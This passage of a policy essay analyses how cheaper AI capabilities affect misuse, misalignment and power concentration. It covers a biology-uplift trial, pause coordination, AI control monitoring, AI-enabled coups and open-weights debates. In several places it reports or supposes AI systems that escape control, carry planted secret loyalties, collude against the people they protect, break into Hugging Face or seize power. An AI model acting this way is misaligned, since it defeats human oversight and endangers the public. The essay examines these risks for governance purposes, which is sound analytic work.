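Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the invented example, the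 core-sequence estimate would change the yearly risk from 1% to about 1.3%, with a range from 0.7% to 2.3%.

Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected much more, predicting on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core sequence. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text.

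The trial is good evidence that practical skill was a serious barrier for novices in 2025, even when they had a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy. But it was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. With so few successes, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

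The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Open models catch up quickly, so people can probably now download ones that are generally at least as capable as those in the trial. A model that chose the right DNA fragments would remove one obstacle that held participants back. Poor manual skill would still be a problem unless automated equipment did the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

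Weak decoupling mainly adds actors who have last year's capabilities, while defenders have this year's. Under intermediate decoupling, defenders would lose that advantage in quality. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies could still run far more copies of their models, which would help them search millions of lines of software for flaws but might do little against an epidemic. Under strong decoupling, publishing one method could raise n from zero to thousands before anyone had acted to lower p.

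### More developers, more chances of a badly trained system

The same formula applies to misaligned AI if n is the number of developers and p is the chance that any given developer builds a system that escapes control. Intent matters much less in this case, because a well-meaning developer who tests a model badly can cause the same disaster as one who doesn't test it at all. There is therefore less reason to expect p to fall as newcomers arrive. It might rise, because small teams are less likely to employ safety specialists.

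The danger also depends on how capable each system is. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying how often a model misbehaves by the harm from each failure, which may grow as models improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of tests, and each year developers halve that rate but the harm from each failure triples. After five years, the model misbehaves in only 0.25% of tests, so a regulator who looked only at test scores would think the problem was nearly solved, but the expected harm is 7.6 times as large.

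Under weak decoupling, supervising the few richest developers addresses much of the danger. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later and can learn from the leaders' mistakes if the leaders publish them. But Pilz and colleagues note that if leaders put safety ahead of capability, their lead over less careful rivals may shrink.

Intermediate decoupling would make a pause much harder to arrange. Suppose a pause works only if every capable developer joins, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The pause would then have a 73% chance of success with three developers, but only 4% with 30. Real developers influence one another, so agreement might spread more easily, but a single refusal would still make the pause fail. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might fail.

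Under strong decoupling, the first developer of a dangerous system might be a small team with no experience of similar systems. Safety methods designed for language models might not work on that system.

Careless developers adopt a safety method only if it requires little staff time and extra compute, causes little delay and barely reduces performance. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford a large safety team, but a group training a similar model on eight graphics processors probably can't. Methods built into free training software are more likely to be adopted, because developers would have to make an effort to remove them. Some safeguards add very little work, delay or compute and barely affect performance. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous biology is one, although it limits a model's knowledge rather than its goals.

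The cost of continuous monitoring is harder to reduce. AI control, a research programme for preventing harm even from misaligned models, may require people or other AI systems to keep checking a model's work. A developer pays for these checks for as long as the model runs and may be tempted to drop them if nothing seems to go wrong.

### Whether many systems would check one another

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that widespread AI makes a takeover by one system less likely, because a rogue AI would make slower progress in a world full of other capable systems. Banks, hospitals and governments with good AI of their own would be harder to hack or deceive. Drago and Laine do accept that concentrating development in one careful organisation would avoid a race.

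Drago and Laine's argument depends on how fast an AI system could improve itself. If it could become overwhelmingly powerful within days, systems that began as its equals would soon be too weak to counter it, and the priority would be never to build it. If improvement took years, others would have time to notice and respond. Drago and Laine consider slower improvement more likely, so they expect wide access to reduce the risk of a takeover on balance.

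Having many AI systems doesn't provide much protection by itself. Many small developers start from the same few open models, so their systems may share the same faults. The systems might also cooperate with one another instead of with the people they are supposed to protect. There was a small warning of this in July, when agents running on several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. For AI systems to keep one another in check, somebody has to set up independent ones as guards and give them the authority to stop an attack.

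Safety research also costs less when capable models need less computing power. A university group that could once study only toy models can train a fairly capable one, give it bad aims and test whether the group's methods detect them. More people can repeat an experiment or find a flaw in it. Under weak decoupling, however, these researchers work on systems less capable than the ones that worry them most, and a method that exposes a weak model's deception may fail on a stronger one. Intermediate decoupling would reduce this problem because a modest budget would be enough to develop a model close to the best, but careless developers could do so too.

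### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what could happen if AI systems replaced them. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, so it describes a possible future danger and not what current models can do. It identifies three developments that would make a coup easier:

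- A leader could have an AI workforce or army that obeys that leader alone.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to them, then wait until the government and armed forces relied on those systems.
- A few people could have much more powerful AI than everyone else and use it to hack military systems or build weapons in secret.

Capabilities that need little computing power do more to prevent power concentration than to prevent misuse or misalignment. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. It expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink for three reasons: training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research might race ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Intermediate decoupling would largely remove the pressure from training costs. But it might strengthen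 the case for government mergers, because a government that feared widespread misuse would have more reason to take control.

Secret loyalties might also become easier to detect. An auditor with much weaker AI than the company it is inspecting may miss a secret loyalty, and that gap would narrow if capable AI needed less computing power. But more developers could also plant secret loyalties, and a customer who uses many suppliers would have more systems to check.

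Cheap models do nothing to stop a head of state from building an openly loyal AI army. The leader doesn't need the world's best AI to replace soldiers and civil servants, only systems that do those jobs well enough. As these systems become cheaper, more governments could afford them, including those with the weakest courts and parliaments. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so the leader might not have to automate the whole army.

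A coup carried out by AI could also end in an AI takeover. Forethought points out that if the systems were secretly misaligned, they might later seize power from the person who gave the orders. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thinks a coup attempt would make this much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to control it.

### What stays concentrated when models are cheap

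If two groups have the same model, the one that can run many more copies is more powerful. Suppose each copy needs one H100. A small group with eight H100s can run eight copies, and a company with a million can run a million. If better algorithms let every chip run ten copies, the group has 80 and the company has 10 million. Both get more work done, but the company still has 125,000 times as many AI workers. Forethought calculates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain.

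Data centres also run models more cheaply than most people can at home. Drago and Laine explain that a provider can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from many customers, while a private owner's chip may be idle for much of the day. They hope that graphics processors will eventually be as common in homes as computers are now. Until then, they suggest hardware that lets people rent computing power without the data centre's owner seeing what they do with it. That would give customers more independence but make it harder for the owner to detect misuse.

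Data could remain scarce after models become cheap. If anyone can use AI to analyse a company's records, for example, whoever holds the records has most of the advantage. Drago and Laine want people and small businesses to keep control of their own data and use it to adapt open models to their needs.

Distribution can also preserve a company's position after it loses its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google adding its chatbot to its search engine and office software. A customer who already depends on those products may not switch to an equally good rival chatbot.

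Drago and Laine worry even about a world in which no company has a monopoly. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would similarly have less reason to invest in people's education, health or goodwill. They call this the intelligence curse.

Cheap AI can both reduce and increase this danger. It lets individuals start businesses and compete with large firms, whereas an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year might be a bargain for an employer but too expensive for the person it replaces. But cheaper AI also gives employers more reason to replace people. Drago and Laine therefore favour tools that make workers more productive over systems that do entire jobs, though they admit that this would only delay the problem. In the longer term, they want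 AI agents that earn income for individual people. Open models would make this possible, but they wouldn't ensure that an ordinary person's agent could compete with a million agents owned by a company.

### When enforcement itself concentrates power

Governments can reduce the number of actors with dangerous AI, but the powers they need to do so are also dangerous. An agency that can inspect every computer can also look for political opponents. Drago and Laine object to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of constant surveillance of everyone. They also criticise a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for an international body that would have to approve the training of any model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below GPT-2's size. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make a takeover worse by creating "a single point of failure".

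Drago and Laine expect governments to centralise AI soon after a serious attack, when frightened voters would accept measures they now oppose. They cite historical work arguing that governments tend to keep much of the power they gain in a crisis. They propose preventing the crisis with better defences, which would remove the main argument for centralising. But defences may not be ready in time, especially against new pathogens, and their own plans for biology include tracking purchases of dangerous materials.

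The table compares how several measures would probably affect the three risks:

| Measure | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best models | More likely, and nobody can withdraw access | More people can study the model or modify it carelessly | Less likely, though owners of many chips gain most |
| Giving many vetted organisations access | Slightly more likely | Outsiders are more likely to find faults | Less likely, if the organisations are truly independent |
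| Merging the leading projects under one government | Less likely, while its security holds | Less domestic racing, but fewer outsiders to catch mistakes | Much more likely |
| Inspecting everyone with capable hardware | Less likely, if inspectors find most violators | A pause becomes easier to enforce | More likely, unless courts can restrain the inspectors |
| Strengthening defences | Less likely to succeed | Some protection against a limited attempt | Little direct effect, but less reason to centralise |

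Forethought favours giving many independent groups access. Ideally, general reasoning and planning abilities would be shared with the public or, if that were too dangerous, at least with many people inside the AI companies, their auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Hacking and weapons design abilities would need tighter limits, with several people monitoring each use. This arrangement could prevent a monopoly without publishing weights, but it depends on the developer having something that others can't easily build, which would not be the case under strong decoupling.

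### Who weighs the risks which way

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, think a misaligned system could destroy humanity, so they accept inspections that they would otherwise find excessive. Drago and Laine think centralised control is the most likely way for ordinary people to lose their power permanently, and would rather accept some danger from widespread AI while building defences against it. Pilz and colleagues would prepare society for most capabilities to spread, but might restrict those that strongly favour attackers or that nobody can control.

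Each side fears an irreversible outcome. Nobody could recover from extinction, and Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might use AI to stay in power indefinitely. An appeal to caution therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. It might help to have evidence on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, how well defences work, and whether courts and parliaments can restrain an agency with access to everyone's computers.

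Governments may also give too little weight to the risks they create themselves. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. That subject suits both governments, since neither gives up power by opposing terrorists. Limits on a president's or a party's own use of AI would be much harder to negotiate, because they would restrain the same people who have to agree to them.

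Reducing misuse and misalignment through enforcement requires more surveillance as decoupling goes further. Under weak decoupling, a government can learn a lot by supervising a few companies that already have lawyers and security staff, and most citizens would hardly notice. The danger of a coup from within one of those companies is also greatest then, so the same supervision can help prevent one if the supervisors answer to more than one person. Under intermediate decoupling, the government would have to watch hundreds or thousands of organisations to get the same assurance. Under strong decoupling, it would have to watch anyone with a few good graphics cards, and might still miss the one dangerous group.

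## Containment, managed diffusion or acceptance

Governments have to decide how long to try to keep a dangerous capability scarce. Supporters of containment would restrict it to a few holders indefinitely. Supporters of managed diffusion expect it to spread, but would control the timing and use the delay to prepare. Others would accept the spread because they think the controls would do more harm than the models. Few people apply the same strategy to every capability, and some who disagree with each other in public make fairly similar practical proposals.

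### Keeping weaponisable models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for containment. They propose deterring rival states and limiting what terrorists can get, since terrorists are less predictable. Threats can deter states because states have data centres to lose. Each great power would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving one state dominance over the others.

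Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. They fear that a similar group could do far worse with a model that guided it through designing, making and spreading a pathogen.

Among technologies with military uses, they would let those that favour defenders spread widely and restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure, because cures take a long time to develop and power and water companies often can't interrupt their service to update software.

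Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale and firmware that disables smuggled chips. Companies would guard their model weights and check who uses their hosted models. States would also agree never to allow the publication of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep secrets from the most capable states, because they think doing so could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

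Tracking chips is the weakest part of the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores, and infer that chip controls substantially limit rogue actors. The correlation shows that models trained with more compute tend to be better, but evidence on algorithmic progress shows that a given skill takes less compute over time.

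Defenders of the plan can reply that its other measures don't depend on compute. A ban on publishing models with a virologist's skills, for example, would cover small models as well as large ones. But governments can enforce a ban or sabotage a project only if they can find the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check projects without revealing the projects' secrets, even in a distant future when development takes less compute, but someone would still have to know where the projects are.

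### If one person could destroy a city

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a much harder case. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

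The US government might try to keep the method secret by closing physics departments. Expelled students would try to guess why, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. The government could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but pieces of glass would remain everywhere. This closely resembles strong decoupling without an expensive first version to serve as a warning.

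Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals, cooperating with one another, or both. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

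Deterrence wouldn't be enough, because a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that a newly discovered weapon might be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers almost four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling of the number each can kill, which is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, or roughly 8% of the range.

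He estimates a much smaller reduction than the near-halving expected for small risks, because he is considering weapons so destructive that a few attackers may be enough.

He concludes that states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems examine the recordings and pass suspicious ones to officers, who can send the police. Encryption would not prevent this monitoring, because the cameras would record what people typed and saw on their screens. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output.

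Such a system would also make mistakes. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, even that ratio would let the system wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and enforce conformity, and that a captured world government might never allow anything better to replace it. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection would require. He also proposes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service so that nobody could buy a machine to make DNA at home.

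The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad laws. A sudden discovery wouldn't appear in any earlier trend, as a supporter of Bostrom could answer, but the same argument would justify preparing for almost any imagined invention. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance. A good map would make it easier to choose among these preparations, though it would, almost by definition, omit a method that takes everyone by surprise.

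### Delay instead of permanent denial

The surveillance that Bostrom describes could also arrive slowly, as in Toner's thought experiment about bombs that need less and less uranium. Lasting containment is much harder than delay. Suppose a set of controls has a 5% chance of failing each year, which gives it a 77% chance of lasting five years. If the capability needs less computing power over time and the chance of failure doubles every year, from 5% in the first year to 80% in the fifth, the chance of lasting five years is only 8%. The controls would still have a 95% chance of lasting the first year, which may be all the time defenders need.

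Toner thinks part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism, and expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft and give defenders time. She agrees with much of this, but thinks these advocates damage their case by presenting the plan as a permanent campaign against terrorists, because listeners reasonably expect that to be invasive and ineffective.

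Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny terrorists access to dangerous capabilities indefinitely, and their analysis suggests a serious objection to managed diffusion. If attackers have a lasting advantage, delaying the spread of these capabilities only postpones the disaster. Toner can answer that denying access indefinitely isn't possible, even if it would be desirable. That is a good reason to prepare for diffusion but, as she acknowledges, it doesn't make diffusion safe.

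She exempts frontier targets and AI takeover from this argument. She doubts that chips with built-in controls would stop terrorists, for example, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about their largest projects.

### The case against exceptional powers

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. They describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get without them. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smuggling, foreign competitors and better algorithms all weaken a cartel based on them.

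Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one primitive nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI usually becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rely on standard-setting organisations, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of creating a new agency modelled on nuclear inspections.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is weakest for capabilities that do most of their harm once they pass a fixed level, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Standards are also better suited to businesses that want to comply than to terrorists. Horowitz and Kahn reply that nobody yet knows whether AI will help unskilled people make such weapons. They add that training more physicists also makes weapons easier to build, yet governments don't regulate physics degrees the way they regulate weapons.

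The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a test for government intervention in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

- restricts activity before there is clear evidence of harm
- burdens people who are not responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

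The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest and voluntary testing before release relatively mild. The June directive against Anthropic seems to have had all three. Nobody had reported an attack, the order cut off legitimate customers, and the government issued it in an unpublished letter.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with fuzzers, programs that test software automatically and have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, and they became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. For biology, they would tighten control of the materials an attacker needs instead of restricting AI.

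The main weakness of a resilience strategy is political. It requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at organising this. If the government rejects controls and then fails to build defences, the country will have neither. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that relying on nonproliferation is even riskier, because a single breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat nonproliferation when nobody had prepared for its failure.

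Kapoor and Narayanan are closer to Toner than the word "acceptance" suggests. They think that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time. They differ from her mainly in the burden they place on anyone who proposes a restriction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further, arguing that restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

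### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed the American industry and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Companies including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The published version lists more than 200 signatories.

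The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. More people can find and fix problems in open models. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions", help startups and researchers get computing power, and treat distillation as legitimate unless someone breaks the law to do it.

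Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He replied a few days later that his company had never called for a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He considers it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to use them for terrorism.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not those models are open. He ranks misuse second. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

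Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He would settle the question by testing models before release. Tests protect people only if someone can block a model that fails, so for a dangerous model his proposal would have to work much like a ban. He thinks the tests would have to be global, and that China might agree because it fears biological attacks too.

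His chip policy targets the frontier, while his testing policy targets a fixed level of capability, so they would fail under different conditions. He argues that, because of scaling laws, China cannot build better models than America's without American chips. That conclusion would no longer follow under intermediate decoupling. Mandatory testing could continue, but it would have to cover many more developers, including some that no government knew about.

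The Next Web objected that Anthropic had made much the same argument as the letter in June. When the government made it withdraw Fable, the company said that other models could do the same things. Amodei can answer that this argument applies only to capabilities that are already available, and that the first release of a new one makes a lasting difference. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers his argument about China a matter of national policy rather than safety, because it treats the same capability as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands.

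Both sides also have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models. Closed developers benefit when governments scrutinise their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn that the largest companies could use safety rules to entrench themselves. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show whether defenders gain more from access than attackers do.

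### Where Washington and Beijing might cooperate

Keeping models from terrorists is one of the few aims that the two leading AI powers share. According to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Treasury officials signalled before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that he and President Xi would discuss threats from non-state actors. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then promised a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

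In the unofficial dialogue published by Brookings, Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, so that malicious users can't switch to whichever country's models have weaker safeguards. The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI and set up an emergency hotline, which would be useful if, for example, a criminal group made its attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

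Michael O'Hanlon supports these ideas but doubts that they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories are much harder to identify from outside than nuclear facilities, and states have never managed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with small, specific projects and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Most of these proposals fit managed diffusion better than containment, because they would help governments notice and respond to misuse without denying anyone the technology.

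Open-source policy matters most for misuse, but it may be the hardest subject for the US and China to discuss. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical advice that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. That may make talks easier to sustain. But shared safeguards achieve little if users can remove them from open models, and the ban on open virologist models that Hendrycks and colleagues want would require the two countries to negotiate open-source policy.

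### Acting before the capability becomes cheap

Others think governments must act before anyone builds the dangerous model. Barnett's restraint regime depends on this, since nobody can reliably delete a model that has spread. Bostrom adds that states cooperate slowly. Decades after the Cold War powers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, they had achieved only limited disarmament. If a danger becomes obvious only weeks before states need protection from it, negotiations that start then will end too late.

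He also wants governments to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, using lasers to enrich uranium could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy. He would discourage research into the method because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bomb material easier to produce. Research into more efficient AI training could similarly make dangerous AI easier to build, but it would also make useful AI cheaper for almost everyone. Slowing it would therefore sacrifice much greater benefits than slowing laser enrichment.

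Acting early means accepting burdens before clear evidence of harm, which is the first feature in Kapoor and Narayanan's test. Bostrom suggests that states could build a surveillance system but leave it mostly unused until they need it, though he admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely. Records of chip sales or plans for a joint inspection agency are much easier to justify in advance, because governments can drop them with little loss if the danger doesn't appear.

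### What the choice depends on

Whether the buffer is long enough depends mainly on how long a defence takes. If open models will match a closed model's hacking ability in six months and most important systems can be repaired in five, controlled access for defenders may be enough. If the repairs take 18 months, another year of delay is very valuable. If nobody knows how to build a defence, delay only gives people time to look for one, and the case for stopping the first model is stronger.

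The offence-defence balance will probably differ between capabilities, so a government could reasonably accept the spread of ordinary coding ability, delay advanced hacking tools and try to prevent the release of a model that designs pathogens. The signatories of the July letter emphasise software and Amodei emphasises biology, and both may be right about their main examples.

People also differ in how much surveillance they would tolerate, and how much privacy they would give up, for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Better evidence can show whether inspections work, but it can't settle that disagreement.

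The table assumes that the aim is to prevent misuse of one dangerous capability.

| Strategy | Weak decoupling | Intermediate decoupling | Strong decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting containment | May work for a few years, then requires ever wider inspections | Has to cover hundreds or thousands of developers | Would need surveillance of individuals, and might still fail |
| Managed diffusion | Fits best, because expensive models usually give months of warning | Less time, and defenders have no lasting advantage in quality | Only works if the discoverer keeps the method private while others prepare |
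| Acceptance with strong defences | Reasonable where defenders can keep up, dangerous for new pathogens | Depends on defences that work against equally capable attackers | Depends entirely on defences already in place |
| Restraint before anyone builds the model | Most feasible, because the first training run is large and visible | Needs agreement from many more developers | Only works if limits on research prevent the discovery |

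Someone who worries most about AI takeover may choose differently, since wide diffusion gives more developers a chance to build a dangerous system by mistake. Under weak decoupling, they have good reason to favour restraint at the frontier while accepting that last year's capabilities will spread. Toner's exemption allows this combination, but it is much harder to maintain both positions under strong decoupling, when a small group could build the first dangerous system with far less computing power than frontier developers use.
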